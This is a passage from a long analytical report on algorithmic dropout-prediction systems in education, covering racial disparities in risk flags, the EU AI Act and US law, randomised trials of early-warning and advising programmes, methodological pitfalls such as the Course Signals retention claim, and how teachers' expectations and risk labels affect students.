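| Massachusetts Amherst | 2.8 times as often | 3.9 times as often |
| Wisconsin–Milwaukee | 2.2 times | 2.9 times |
| Texas A&M | 2.4 times | 2.3 times |

EAB replied that its analysis was meant to reveal existing disparities and push universities to act on them. Critics feared that advisers would instead steer Black students out of mathematics and science and into majors that looked safer.

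The ratios compare flag rates, which can differ this widely even when the scores are accurate, as in the earlier two-group example. Judging Navigate requires knowing how many of the flagged students in each group later left. The documents did establish that two students with the same academic record could get different ratings because of their race, which students had no other way to learn.

Texas A&M announced later that month that it would remove race from its model. The effect on its ratings is unclear. Leaving out attributes such as race barely changed the predictions in Yu and colleagues' tests, but it made Virginia's course model less reliable for Black students. A university that drops race from its model should compare outcomes by group before and after the change.

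### Who has to check the errors by group

The European Union has the clearest legal duties, but they have not taken effect. The EU's AI Act lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. The list does not name dropout prediction, so its status depends on how it is used. A score that decides who goes into a remedial class or an easier programme probably falls under the third use. A model that predicts course results and adjusts a student's teaching to match may fall under the second. If a score only prompts a phone call from an adviser, a supplier could argue that it falls outside the list.

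The supplier of a covered product must examine its training data for bias and document the product's accuracy for the groups it is meant to be used on. A public school or university must also assess the likely effects on people's rights before using it. The supplier has these duties even when staff make the final decision, because the Act's exemption for minor aids to human decisions does not cover systems that profile individuals. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

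No U.S. federal law specifically requires vendors or schools to measure a risk model's errors by group. Civil rights laws prohibit schools and colleges that take federal money from discriminating by race, sex or disability, but these laws are easier to use against a model that takes race as an input than against one whose error rates merely differ by group. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue under the main law on racial discrimination over unequal effects alone, and an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

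That leaves the purchase as the main point of control. In *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), J. B. Branch proposes that states set common purchasing rules, require an impact assessment for high-risk systems and monitor how products perform after purchase. Branch also wants states to give districts technical help, because many districts cannot evaluate a vendor's claims or negotiate a protective contract.

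A contract could require the vendor to announce changes to the factors and to let the buyer keep every score it issues. The Ontario tests under vendor restrictions showed that a closed model is harder to correct than to check. A check needs only the scores, the students' groups and their outcomes, and Nevada has all three. The ninth graders it scored in 2022–23 were due to graduate in spring 2026, so the state could now calculate each group's false alarm rate and miss rate without access to the model's weights.

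## Trials and before-and-after comparisons of student outcomes

A model can rank students accurately without improving their outcomes. The estimate from Wisconsin was too imprecise to show whether flags help students graduate. Randomised trials give firmer evidence. Researchers randomly assign schools or students to a treatment group, which gets the programme, or a control group, which carries on as usual. Any difference between the groups then comes from the programme or from chance.

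Most early-warning programmes combine a prediction with extra help. If the treatment group gets both and the control group gets neither, the trial measures their combined effect. To isolate the effect of the prediction, a trial must give both groups the same help and show the predictions only to the treatment group's staff. Of the trials below, only the Dutch one and part of the Guatemalan one do this.

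A trial needs many more students to show whether a programme narrows a gap between groups than to show whether it works overall. Suppose the overall estimate has a margin of error of 4 points. If researchers split the students into two equal groups and compare the programme's effects, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points, because each group's estimate is less certain and the difference combines both uncertainties. Reducing it to 4 points would take about four times as many students. The increase in the margin can be smaller when researchers assign whole schools to the programme, since both groups attend the same schools.

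### Programmes in American high schools

Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, tested the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS) in 73 high schools in three Midwestern states, with 37,671 first- and second-year students. In EWIMS, a staff team reviews data on attendance, behaviour and grades, assigns support to flagged students, and checks their progress. The researchers assigned 37 schools to start in 2014–15 and 36 to wait a year.

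| After one year | EWIMS schools | Control schools |
|---|---|---|
| Missed 10% or more of school time | 10% | 14% |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% |
| Had a grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% |
| Received a suspension | 9% | 9% |
| Had too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% |

Only the differences in absence and course failure were statistically significant. Both are large for such a short programme, but the drop in course failures did not reduce the number of students short of credits. The students who benefited may have been those who would otherwise have failed one course and still earned enough credits.

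It is also unclear how the programme worked. Nearly all the schools carried out little of the planned process. EWIMS schools did not review data more often than control schools, or offer more help or different kinds of help. Teachers may have given students more attention in ways the study did not record, or become more reluctant to give failing marks.

Evidence for ESSA's *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS)*, a review for schools choosing programmes, rates this evidence "strong" and gives an average effect size of 0.23 standard deviations. That average probably leaves out some outcomes, because a common conversion gives about 0.23 for the difference in absence alone and about 0.10 for the average over all five rows of the table. The study's official summary gives no results by race or income, so it does not show which groups gained. American Institutes for Research,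 which had developed EWIMS, also produced the trial plan, *Evaluation of the Early Warning and Intervention Monitoring System* (2014).

Martha Mac Iver and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested a more expensive programme in 41 high schools in a southern state and published the results in 2019. Each of the 20 treatment schools got a half-time coach, who built a team to monitor ninth graders' attendance, behaviour and course failures. The coach and outside support cost about $44,000 per school per year, according to a review by the federal Institute of Education Sciences.

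*Overview and Evaluation of an Early Warning Indicator and Intervention System* (Davis and Mac Iver, 2022) reports a small reduction in chronic absence, with an effect size of 0.12, and no significant effect on passing courses. The unadjusted absence rates were 16.5% in treatment schools and 16.6% in control schools, and the effect appears only after adjusting for differences such as students' earlier attendance. Such adjustment is normal, but with so few schools the result depends heavily on it.

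Every school in the study had access to the state's early-warning data, so the trial measured the effect of adding a coach and a team. The contrast between the two groups of schools was weaker than planned because only nine of the coaches held team meetings every two weeks. Schools where coaches did more had better attendance and grades, but they may also have been better run. Davis and Mac Iver do not report separate effects by race or income. About 38% of the 7,985 students were African American, so the trial might have detected a large difference in effect between Black and White students. Only 2% were Latino, which is too few to estimate a separate effect.

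#### A 2026 trial of mentoring for flagged students

The most recent large trial, reported in *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment* (Dee, Gibbs and colleagues, 2026), followed 2,528 ninth graders in two poor urban districts through to graduation. Every student had at least two of six risk factors, such as poor attendance or failing two core courses. The programme offered a professional case manager, tutoring, contact with families and help with planning for college or work. It excluded students with more than 17 days of suspension.

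| Students who entered ninth grade | Control group graduating in four years | Effect of an offer, in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| District A, 2017 | 71% | +1.2 | ±5.5 |
| District B, 2017 | 73% | +5.7 | ±6.9 |
| District B, 2018 | 75% | −8.8 | ±6.3 |
| All | 73% | −1.4 | ±3.9 |

Only about a third of the students who got an offer enrolled. In District B's 2017 cohort, over a third of those who eventually enrolled had done so by December of ninth grade, and they averaged about 20 hours of tutoring. In the 2018 cohort, data transfer problems delayed the lists of eligible students. Fewer than 5% had enrolled by December, and enrolled students averaged five hours of tutoring.

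Late and limited support could explain why the 2018 cohort did not gain, but not why it did worse than the control group. Dee and colleagues cautiously suggest that an offer of support may have changed students' access to other help. Chance could also explain part of the difference.

The researchers planned in advance to compare effects by sex, race, age, number of risk factors and predicted chance of graduating. They found little sign of a benefit for any of these groups in the full sample. Students with disabilities did gain in both District B cohorts, but this comparison was not planned and covers only 292 students. In the control group, 59% of students with disabilities graduated on time, compared with about 80% of other students, so the gain would narrow a wide gap if it could be repeated.

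In the control group, 73% of students graduated on time without the programme although they had met the risk criteria, so their flags were false alarms. Even perfect support could therefore have changed the outcome for only about a quarter of the students offered it. Better targeting might make such programmes more effective, but this trial could not test that because it selected all its students by the same rule.

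Dee and colleagues also review Check & Connect, a programme in which mentors monitor students' attendance and grades. It reduced dropout in two early trials with 94 and 147 students. A later trial with 553 ninth graders found no effect on graduation, and in a trial with 9,489 younger students in Chicago, the programme improved only middle schoolers' attendance. Larger education trials tend to find smaller effects. A review they cite, covering 1,942 estimates, found an average effect size of 0.30 in studies with up to 100 students and 0.05 in those with at least 2,000. By that standard, the effects on absence in the two trials of school teams were larger than usual.

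### What the prediction adds

Plak and colleagues (2022), in *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education*, ran a randomised experiment at a large Dutch university where counsellors already advised first-year students. In the experiment, an early-warning system gave counsellors information about individual students' risk. The system accurately predicted which students were at risk, but counselling with this information did not reduce dropout or improve grades.

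This experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the predictions, since students could see a counsellor with or without them. Plak and colleagues suggest that counsellors might also need feedback they can act on and advice on what to do. A score can indicate that a student may leave, but not whether the cause is money, illness or the wrong course. The published abstract does not state the smallest effect the experiment could have detected, or whether the results differed by group.

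Guatemala ran a much larger test. Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman (2021), in *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention*, studied 4,000 public primary schools with about 76,000 sixth graders a year. More than a third of sixth graders at these schools did not go on to seventh grade. The researchers randomly divided the schools into four sets of 1,000:

- Control schools got nothing.
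- Training schools got a half-day course and a short manual on keeping students in school, for instance by explaining what education adds to earnings and helping families apply for scholarships.
- List schools got the same training and the names of their students at high risk.
- Reminder schools got the training, the list and five monthly messages to the principal.

The government had good reason to expect the list to help, because its model identified 82% of the students who would drop out, while principals and teachers had officially reported fewer than 5% of them. Part of that difference may be because each student whom staff reported added to their paperwork.

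The programme reduced dropout by 1.3 percentage points overall and cost under $3 per student. But schools that received the list did no better than schools that received only the training.

| What schools received | Change in dropout, all students | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | −1.5 points | −3.2 | +0.3 |
| Training and list | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Training, list and reminders | −1.3 | −1.3 | −1.3 |

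Based on the published standard errors, the list's own effect was probably between a further reduction of about half a point and an increase of about 1.5 points, so a large benefit is unlikely. Teachers may already have known who was struggling, even if they did not report it, and the training had told them to focus on those students.

However, the list may have changed who benefited. Before the programme, school staff were 50% more likely to mark a boy as at risk than a girl, although boys were 13% less likely to drop out. Only boys gained from training alone, but boys and girls gained equally with the list. Haimovich and colleagues think the list may have corrected a biased view of who needed help, though they call this evidence suggestive. The estimates for boys and girls have margins of error of almost 2 points. This is still the best experimental evidence that a prediction can spread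 help more fairly, and it comes from a comparison with staff judgement, which most audits of models don't include.

Students with the highest predicted risk gained almost 3 points, and those with the lowest risk gained nothing. This was also true in the schools without a list, so the training alone seems to have reached many of the students most at risk. The poorest areas benefited less. The researchers had excluded districts with few secondary schools and the smallest primary schools, because children there often had nowhere to continue their education. Among participating schools, the gain was 2 points in large schools and half a point, which was not statistically significant, in small ones.

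Although the schools were assigned at random, the treatment schools started with higher dropout than the control schools (36% compared with 34%). Haimovich and colleagues therefore compared each school's dropout with its own rate the year before. They found no effect when they applied the same method to the year before the programme existed, which makes the correction more credible.

### Advising at eleven universities

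Georgia State University is the best-known American example of advising based on student data. It tracked all of its 30,000 students for more than 800 kinds of mistake, such as registering for the wrong course. Timothy Renick, who led the work, said in an interview for Academic Impressions' *How Georgia State University Plans to Use Predictive Analytics* that many institutions used predictive data but nobody had done a validated study of its effects. Georgia State then led Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), a trial of its approach at 11 public universities.

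Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* reports on a trial that began in 2016 with students who came from low-income families or were the first in their family to attend college. Half of them got an additional adviser, who helped them plan their degree and contacted them when an alert showed they were going off course. These advisers usually had no more than 150 students each. The other students got their university's ordinary advising. The report gives results for 10,037 students after six years.

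In both groups, 70% graduated. With this many students, the trial could probably have detected a gain of 3 percentage points. There was also no significant effect on graduation among Black students, students from underrepresented minorities, first-generation students or recipients of federal grants for low-income students. Arnold Ventures' *Long term follow up of a randomized controlled trial*, a summary by one of the trial's funders, reports that there had been no effect after four years either.

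Georgia State was the exception.

| Georgia State students | Control group graduating in six years | With the additional adviser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61% | 68% | +7 points |
| Black | 55% | 70% | +15 |
| Not Black | 68% | 69% | +1 |

If this result is right, the programme closed a 13-point gap. The difference between its effects on Black students and others was also significant, which is rare in these trials. But the researchers examined two outcomes at 11 universities and counted a result as significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance. About two of the 22 comparisons would pass that test if the programme had no effect. The two that passed were this one and one at the University of California, Riverside, where the share of students who had graduated or were still enrolled was 5 points lower with the additional adviser.

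The Georgia State result is less likely to be due to chance than it might appear, because the university designed the programme, was the only one to continue it after the third year, and had also seen gains among Black students at the four-year check. (Ithaka S+R mostly reports that the programme ran there for six years, but in one place says it ended in spring 2020.) The size of the effect is less certain, since the estimate comes from only 418 Black students at one university.

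Ithaka S+R suggests that Black students gained more partly because they got more help. Over four years, advisers averaged 23.3 contacts with each Black student and 21.2 with each other student. That 10% difference can hardly explain why the effect was 15 points for Black students and 1 point for the others. The alerts did not use race, so the extra contact did not come from a model that treated Black students as riskier.

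The gain at Georgia State came from giving students another adviser with a small caseload. The trial did not test prediction even there, because the university was already tracking its students, including those in the control group. The other ten universities had trouble putting all the parts of the programme in place, and the pandemic disrupted the students' last years. The trial therefore does not show that the same advising would fail elsewhere if a university carried it out in full.

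### Chicago's rise in graduation

Districts rarely assign early-warning systems to schools at random, so most claims of success compare results before and after adoption. Education Week reported in 2025 that schools working with the GRAD Partnership, a coalition that supports early-warning and student-support systems, had cut chronic absence by 28% and course failures by 32%. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Student success systems show dramatic impact on course failure, chronic absenteeism rates* reports that chronic absence fell from 29% to 21%. But chronic absence also fell nationally as schools recovered from the pandemic, from about 28% in 2021–22 to about 23% two years later, so more than half of the drop in the partnership's schools might have happened anyway. Those schools improved faster than the national average, but schools that volunteer for such a programme may differ from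 the rest.

In Chicago, the share of ninth graders who were on track rose from 57% in 2006–07 to 82% in 2012–13. The district's five-year graduation rate for the same two ninth-grade classes rose from about 57% in 2011 to about 77% in 2017.

A rough calculation shows how much of the rise the indicator could explain. In the original Chicago research, 81% of on-track students graduated in four years, compared with 22% of the others. If the newly on-track students were as likely to graduate as earlier on-track students, the expected gain is

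(0.82 − 0.57) × (0.81 − 0.22) = 0.15

or 15 points, which is most of the 20-point rise. The national graduation rate rose by only about 6 points over the same period. Researchers at the UChicago Consortium also found that schools whose on-track rates improved early had earlier gains in graduation, which is stronger evidence than the citywide trend.

The calculation would give the same answer if something else had improved both ninth grade and graduation. Several other things changed in Chicago during these years:

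- The district opened new schools, including charter schools, and closed others.
- Students entered high school with better test scores.
- Schools suspended fewer students.
- Students had more ways to make up failed courses, including online.
- The district judged schools partly on their on-track rates.

The last change makes the on-track rate harder to interpret. Students are on track because teachers gave them passing marks, so a school can raise its rate by teaching better or by failing fewer students for the same work. The Consortium's researchers found that grades rose across the whole range, not only at the pass mark, and that average college entrance scores did not fall even though more weak students stayed in school. Easier marking is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

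The graduation figures also had errors. In 2015, after journalists found that schools had recorded some dropouts as transfers, the district lowered several years of published rates by about 2 to 3 points, a small correction compared with the total rise.

Black boys had some of the largest gains. Their on-track rate rose 28 points, from 43% in 2005 to 71% in 2013. The rate for all students rose 25 points from 2007 to 2013, so the gap narrowed only modestly. Chicago's results make it plausible that a district can raise graduation rates by concentrating on ninth grade, but they cannot separate the effect of the indicator from the effect of the staff time, meetings and pressure that came with it. The indicator was also a simple count of credits and failed courses, so the results provide little evidence about the value of more complex models.

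### Georgia State's earlier record

Georgia State's reputation comes from gains it made before the trial. *Implementing and Evaluating a Large Multi-Institution Proactive Advising Intervention* (Renick and Alamuddin, 2018) presented these gains as the reason to expand the university's approach. Its six-year graduation rate rose from 32% in 2003 to 54% in 2014. The rate rose from 29% among Black students and 22% among Hispanic students to well over 50% for both groups. The university reported that both groups, and students with federal grants for low incomes, were by then graduating at about the same rate as its students overall or higher.

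Predictive advising can explain little of this rise. The students counted in the 2014 six-year graduation rate enrolled in 2008 and were about to start their fifth year when Georgia State introduced its system in 2012. The rate then changed little for several years, although later students had the system for longer. Alerts may still have helped students graduate sooner or with fewer wasted credits, which a six-year rate does not measure.

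The university made many other changes during those years. It put new students into small groups that took classes together, paid successful students to tutor others, redesigned its introductory mathematics courses, and gave small grants to students who were about to lose their place over an unpaid bill. It also hired 42 more advisers when the alerts began. These measures could have helped Black and low-income students most, since they were more likely to struggle with fees or introductory courses.

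The income comparison has another weakness. Federal rules changed around 2009, and the recession lowered many families' incomes, so far more students qualified for the grants. The low-income group of 2014 therefore included students who would not have qualified in 2003, and some of them were probably better prepared for college. Including them could narrow the measured gap even if the poorest students' prospects stayed the same.

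The MAAPS control group also raises doubts about whether the racial gap had closed. Among the Georgia State students who started in 2016 and got ordinary advising, 55% of Black students graduated within six years, compared with 68% of others. These figures are not directly comparable with the university-wide ones, because the trial included only low-income and first-generation students, counted degrees from any university, and covered the pandemic. But if race no longer predicted graduation at the university, a gap of that size would be unlikely in a random half of its disadvantaged students.

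### How Course Signals appeared to raise retention

Purdue's Course Signals warns students with a traffic light. In 2012, Kimberly Arnold and Matthew Pistilli of Purdue reported that students who took two or more courses with Signals stayed at the university at much higher rates than students who took none. Purdue later publicized the advantage as 21%.

In 2013 Mike Caulfield, an educational technologist, pointed out that the comparison might reverse cause and effect. Students who stay longer take more courses, so they have more chances to take one with Signals. An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose Signals has no effect on anyone, 200 of 1,000 entering students leave after the first term, and each student has a 50% chance of taking a Signals course in each term they are enrolled.

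| Signals courses taken in the first year | Left after one term | Stayed | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 67% |
| One | 100 | 400 | 80% |
| Two | 0 | 200 | 100% |

All the students with two Signals courses stayed, because nobody can take the second course without staying for a second term. Grouping students by what they took in the first term, before anyone could leave, avoids this problem. Of the 500 who took a Signals course that term, 400 (80%) stayed, the same share as among the 500 who did not.

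Alfred Essa, an analyst of educational data, made the same point with a simulation in which students randomly received chocolates instead of Signals courses. The chocolates also appeared to improve retention. Purdue does not seem to have published a corrected estimate. The criticism removes the main evidence that Signals kept students in college, though it does not prove that Signals had no effect.

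Studies that compare students by how much help they got can overstate the effect of that help. A student who leaves in October cannot attend ten meetings with an adviser, so students with ten meetings will appear to do better even if the meetings had no effect. The trials avoid this problem by comparing all students who were offered help, whether or not they used it, with all students who were not.

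### Helping those who would benefit most

An early-warning model estimates what will happen to a student without help. A school deciding whom to help needs a different number, which is how much the help would change. If Y(1) is a student's outcome with help, Y(0) the outcome without it, and x the student's records, the expected benefit is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Researchers can't observe how the same student would do both with and without help. But if a trial assigns help at random, they can compare similar students who did and did not get it.

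*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) reports a trial with more than 53,000 students at community colleges in New York. The colleges sent randomly chosen students texts and emails reminding them to renew their application for federal financial aid. The reminders raised the share who applied by the June deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

The researchers then estimated what would have happened in 2017 if the colleges could have reminded only half of the students. Choosing students at random would have produced half of the total gain. Choosing those with the highest estimated benefit would have produced about 68%, and the researchers' best method about 75%. Choosing those least likely to apply, as an early-warning system would, would have produced a smaller gain than choosing at random.

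The best method used a simple assumption, that a reminder adds the same amount, δ, to every student's log-odds of applying:

log-odds with a reminder = log-odds without a reminder + δ

If δ is about 0.27, which matches the average gain in 2017, a student's chance of applying rises from 10% to 13%, from 50% to 57%, or from 90% to 92%. The gain is largest for students in the middle. A text about next year's aid could do little for many of the students least likely to apply, because they had already left college.

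This result does not justify always passing over the students at highest risk, who gained the most in Guatemala. A reminder helps people who intend to act but forget, while a student who is failing three courses may respond only to intensive tutoring. Who benefits, and how much, therefore has to be measured for each kind of help. That is difficult for a single district, because Athey and colleagues' detailed estimates of individual benefit were noisy even with 25,000 students in the 2017 trial. Their simpler method did better because it combined an ordinary risk prediction with the results of the trial.

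The New York study measured early applications for aid, not whether students stayed in college, and it did not compare the targeting rules by race or income. Choosing students by expected benefit could narrow or widen a gap between groups. Suppose a college has 100 tutoring places, and tutoring raises the chance of passing by 5 percentage points for the students at highest risk and 15 for students at medium risk. Low-income students make up 80% of the highest-risk group and 40% of the medium-risk group.

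| Who gets the 100 places | Additional low-income students who pass | Additional other students who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Students at highest risk | 4 | 1 |
| Students at medium risk | 6 | 9 |

Choosing students by benefit helps more low-income students and more of the other students than choosing by risk does. But if the college has equal numbers of low-income and other students, choosing by benefit widens the gap between the two groups, while choosing by risk narrows it.

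## How staff and students respond to risk labels

In the Dutch and Guatemalan trials, staff who received risk predictions got no better results overall than staff who did not. Researchers have studied how people read and act on risk scores far less than they have studied the models. Most of the direct evidence comes from interviews and advisers' own logs. The evidence on how teachers' expectations affect students is stronger, but those studies did not use early-warning labels.

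### Principals in Wisconsin

REL Midwest, a federally funded education laboratory, and the state's education department carried out the study of Wisconsin principals that found a weak link between the dropout scores and help for students. They did this some time before July 2016, and the study was still unpublished when Clune and Knowles summarised it. The state later released a copy to a journalist in response to a public records request. *WI DPI and Midwest REL DEWS study* (Feathers, 2023) documents the release.

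Clune and Knowles's brief summary gives no sample size or response rate, so it is unclear how many principals the finding covers. The finding is still fairly credible, because Knowles built the system and had little reason to understate its use.

The state's training sessions covered how to interpret and use the scores, but the state had no rewards, penalties or money to make schools act. Clune and Knowles write that such a policy often has "just enough power to reach the threshold of the school", and what happens next depends on the school.

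Clune and Knowles do not report whether the state's list or the schools' own lists of at-risk students were right more often. They suggested a dashboard where schools could add or remove names and record the help each student got. The dashboard would also have let researchers check whether the students whom principals removed from the list went on to graduate.

### Advisers at an Ontario college

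In *This is not a data problem*, McConvey and Guha (2024) look more closely at how a score reaches staff. They spent four months in 2023 at Centennial College in Ontario, where McConvey works, and interviewed 33 people. The college had started using its early-alert scores in 2022–23. The two composite students described earlier come from this fieldwork.

Each adviser at the college has an assigned group of students marked red, yellow or green, but cannot see the probability behind the colour. For new students, the model relied mainly on a combination of age, programme and the season in which they applied. This surprised the advising team, which had long used its own informal rules for spotting students in trouble. Nobody could explain why those three factors mattered, so the team could not work out what help to offer in response. But the data office had told the team that ten years of records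 supported the result, and a director said it was "hard to argue with that".

The director also trusted the data office to check the model for bias, but the office had no process for doing so. The data scientist who built the model would say only that its accuracy was "more than half". Advisers therefore had little basis for deciding when to overrule a colour rating. The team did build a dashboard to look for the reasons behind a student's rating.

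Only one of the 33 people interviewed was an adviser, and the researchers did not observe advisers meeting students. The study is good evidence of what the college told its staff about the scores, but much weaker evidence of how often advisers followed them.

### What advisers know that the records leave out

Overriding a risk score makes sense if staff have useful information that the score leaves out. For example, a teacher may see that a teenage mother who looks likely to drop out on paper is independent and well organised. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that advisers had such information at Georgia State, the one university in the eleven-campus trial where additional advising raised graduation. Five specially trained advisers, working three at a time, logged 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 actions they took in each, such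 as correcting a student's timetable or recommending career counselling.

The researchers paired students who had nearly identical records. Let X be a student's records, A the adviser's action and Y the student's later result. If advisers used only the records, and their actions had no effect, knowing the action would not improve a prediction of the result:

P(Y | A, X) = P(Y | X)

To test this, the researchers randomly swapped the actions within pairs many times and compared the shuffled data with the real data. For five of the 20 actions, the real pattern was unlikely to be due to chance. For instance, students whose adviser helped them develop a degree plan were more likely to have a grade average of at least 3.5 that term. Students whose adviser corrected their timetable were less likely to reach that average, perhaps because the adviser had noticed a problem missing from the records.

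These five actions made up 67% of everything the advisers did, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of actions were "plausibly" targeted using outside knowledge. For those five actions, this is closer to an upper limit than a measurement, because it counts every use of them. The equation also fails if an action changes the result, or if students who plan to return are the ones who ask for timetable advice. The researchers matched students on their records at enrolment, so an adviser who reacted to last term's college grades could seem to have outside knowledge, although an alert system could use those grades too.

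The advisers' written comments are more direct evidence. They mention money trouble, career plans and family circumstances. Some students left because they found a college that suited them better. A model would count that as a failure, though a good adviser might encourage it. But the researchers did not have the original risk scores, so they could not count how often advisers disagreed with them.

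Eegdeman, Cornelisz and colleagues (2022), in *Computer or teacher*, compared teachers' predictions of dropout with those of algorithms. Nine teachers on a Dutch vocational sports programme predicted which of 95 new students would drop out in their first year; 24 did. At the start, the teachers did better than the algorithms, mainly because they recognised a few students at very high risk whom the algorithms missed. After ten weeks, when grades and absences were available, the algorithms did better. Combining the two rankings identified more of the students who dropped out than either did alone, but a flag from the combined ranking was no more likely to be correct.

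This suggests that staff should feel freest to override a score at enrolment, when the records contain the least information. But the study covers one small programme, and the teachers made their predictions for research, not in response to a flag. Overriding scores can add bias. Schechtman and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Green and Chen in which people followed risk scores selectively, often in ways that amplified existing biases. A college that allows overrides should therefore record them and compare them across student groups.

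### How teachers' expectations affect students

The main fear about labels is that a teacher who sees one will expect less of the student, who will then do worse. The best-known evidence that expectations matter is Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson's 1968 experiment. They told teachers that certain students were about to have a growth spurt in learning, citing a test that did not exist. Those students then made larger gains than their classmates, as the Upjohn Institute's *Are Teachers' Expectations for Students Systematically Biased?* recounts. Hill and Jones later found in North Carolina school records that higher teacher expectations raised test scores in grades 4 to 8.

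Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang (2018), in *Teacher Expectations Matter*, followed 6,060 students for much longer, using the survey of 2002 tenth graders that Gándara and colleagues later used to test prediction models. Two teachers had said how far they expected each student to go in school, and they often disagreed. The researchers used one teacher's answer to account for what both teachers could see in the student, and treated the remaining disagreement as random. If one teacher knew something about a student that the other did not, this method would overstate the effect of expectations.

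One study estimates that raising teachers' expectations by 10% increases college completion by about 1.2%. In the study's sample, where 45% of students finished college, that would be an increase of about half a percentage point. Students whose teachers expected more of them also spent more time on homework, had higher grades in twelfth grade and expected more of themselves.

On average, teachers were too optimistic about their students, but white teachers were less optimistic about Black students. Papageorge and colleagues point out that the white teachers' expectations of Black students were therefore more accurate, and that this accuracy put those students at a disadvantage. They also cite earlier research in which white teachers had lower expectations than Black teachers for the same Black student.

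Even an accurate risk score could harm a student by lowering a teacher's expectations. Suppose a teacher believes that a student has an 80% chance of graduating, and a well-calibrated model puts it at 60%. If the teacher's optimism was helping the student, seeing the score could reduce that benefit. The score could also prompt the teacher to give more help, which might outweigh any loss of confidence. In *Lost in Translation* (2022), a study based on interviews with experts, an assistant professor worried that teachers who saw a low score "might allocate more of their limited time to other students". The study did not measure whether teachers do this.

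The evidence from real labels is limited. The Wisconsin analysis compared students on either side of the high-risk threshold. Its results make a large average harm from the label unlikely for those students, provided their schools saw the labels. But the estimate combines any damage from lower expectations with any benefit from extra help, and it is far too imprecise to detect an effect of half a point.

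An experiment could separate the effect of an early-warning flag from the effect of a student's race by showing teachers the same student's file with and without the flag, and varying the student's stated race. No such experiment seems to have been published. The closest is a study listed in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments. It measures teachers' beliefs and recommendations before and after they learn how students compare academically.

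### What students say about being scored

Students often do not know that they have a score. Centennial College never tells them, and at Georgia State only advisers could see the risk level. Secrecy keeps students from being discouraged by reading the label, but they can still notice that a teacher treats them differently. It also prevents them from correcting a wrong record or contesting a rating. McConvey and Guha worry that students will change how they study to avoid a bad rating, but students would do this only if they knew or suspected that the college was rating them.

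The most detailed student reaction comes from Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students at a high school near Milwaukee. They learned about Wisconsin's system from a Markup reporter, who explained its error rates. Newton objected to any attempt to predict whether students would graduate, and said the words "high risk" do not motivate a struggling student. Townsend wanted the state to use the predictions to improve schools like the ones she had attended in Milwaukee.

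Both were leaders of their school's Black Student Union, and they were reacting to a journalist's description of the system as often wrong. Their account explains why a label can hurt, but it cannot show how most students would feel, including those who got useful help after being flagged. Finding that out would require a survey of randomly chosen students, both flagged and unflagged.

Townsend also describes a counsellor who would not recommend her for advanced courses because she had struggled in earlier ones. With encouragement from Newton and her parents, she enrolled in two and enjoyed them. She does not connect the counsellor's advice with a risk score. Removing the scores would not stop staff from underestimating students, though a low opinion of a student might become firmer if a score seemed to confirm it.

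### Whether prediction blames students for failing schools

Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, argue that dropout prediction reproduces injustice "regardless of the accuracy of such systems". If Black students drop out more often because their schools have less money and punish them more harshly, an accurate model will learn that pattern from its training data and treat it as each student's own risk. The school then tries to change the student. They trace this way of thinking to the 1960s, when American researchers described minority students as "culturally deprived" and as "potential dropouts". The objection would still apply to a model with equal error rates across groups, because it could still direct attention away from the schools.

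The Ontario college fits this description. Two of the three items that mattered most for new students were the programme and the season of entry, and the college decides which programmes to offer and when they start. If winter entrants often fail, the college might need to change its winter intake. But McConvey and Guha report that the predictions led only to action aimed at individual students.

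Madaio and colleagues also cite the algorithm the British government used to set grades in 2020, when school exams were cancelled. It lowered the grades of students from poorer areas, and the government withdrew it after protests. This case is only partly comparable to early-warning models, because the algorithm determined grades directly, while a flag harms a student only if people respond to it badly.

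Defenders of prediction reply that inequality between schools is the reason to identify at-risk students early. They argue that a ninth grader at a struggling school will have left before most reforms take effect, and that ignoring the risk does not reduce it. Wisconsin's education department defended its scores in similar terms. Without a model, schools must also rely on staff judgement, which has its own biases. In Guatemala, staff were more likely to mark boys as at risk, although girls dropped out more often.

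This reply is convincing only if a flag leads to help that works, and most of the trials found little or no effect on graduation. It also gives no reason to make predictions about students rather than schools. Chicago used its on-track rate partly to judge schools, and in Wisconsin, data about schools identified a group of students whose dropout rate was nearly as high as that of the group identified from individual records. Districts can use the same records to find schools that need more teachers as well as students who need tutors.

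Researchers could test several claims in this dispute. A district could hide the flags for a random half of the students near the threshold, then ask teachers what they expect of each student. It could randomly divide a fixed budget between individual tutoring and improvements to whole schools, and compare graduation rates by race and income. Researchers could also check whether schools that adopt flags become less likely to change their discipline rules or course schedules, as the structural criticism implies.

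Other parts of the dispute are about values and cannot be settled with data on graduation rates. They include whether a state may score a child partly by race and whether students have a right to know their scores. Madaio and colleagues also want people from marginalised communities to be able to stop a project that cannot be made fair, and whether they should have that power does not depend on how well the model predicts.
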